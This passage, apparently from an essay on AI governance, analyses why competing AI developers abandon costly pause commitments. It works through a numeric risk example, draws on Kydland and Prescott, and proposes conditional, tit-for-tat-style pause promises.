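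A singleton would also have its own dangers, because no competitors would be left to correct its mistakes or shelter people if it became a tyrant.

### Developers and their own promises

AI developers also face pressure to drop commitments that put them at a competitive disadvantage. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not.

The case against a unilateral pause is that competitors may take over the work. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one each release ten models. Each of the careful developer's releases carries a 0.1% risk of disaster, and each of the careless developer's carries a 0.3% risk, so the total risk is about 4%. If the careful developer pauses and nobody replaces its releases, the risk falls to about 3%. If the careless developer replaces all ten, the risk rises to about 6%. With these numbers, the pause reduces the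 danger only if the careless developer replaces fewer than a third of the missing releases.

A developer can't easily check these numbers, and it has a strong incentive to believe it is the careful one. If every developer reasons this way, nobody will pause. A promise to pause also has the same weakness as the government promises that Kydland and Prescott studied. If a company can drop its promise as competition gets tougher, outsiders have little reason to rely on it.

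A developer could instead promise to pause if its main competitors do the same. Like tit for tat, this would protect the developer from losing ground to competitors that carry on, and it would give each competitor a reason to agree. The developers would need a way to check that everyone had stopped, and one of them would still have to make the first offer.

Anthropic's decision fits the prediction that competition wears away expensive commitments, but one decision can't show how common this is. It also concerned the company's own conduct, not its models' norms. A developer can drop a promise to pause and still train its AIs to be honest, especially if customers will pay more for an AI they can trust.
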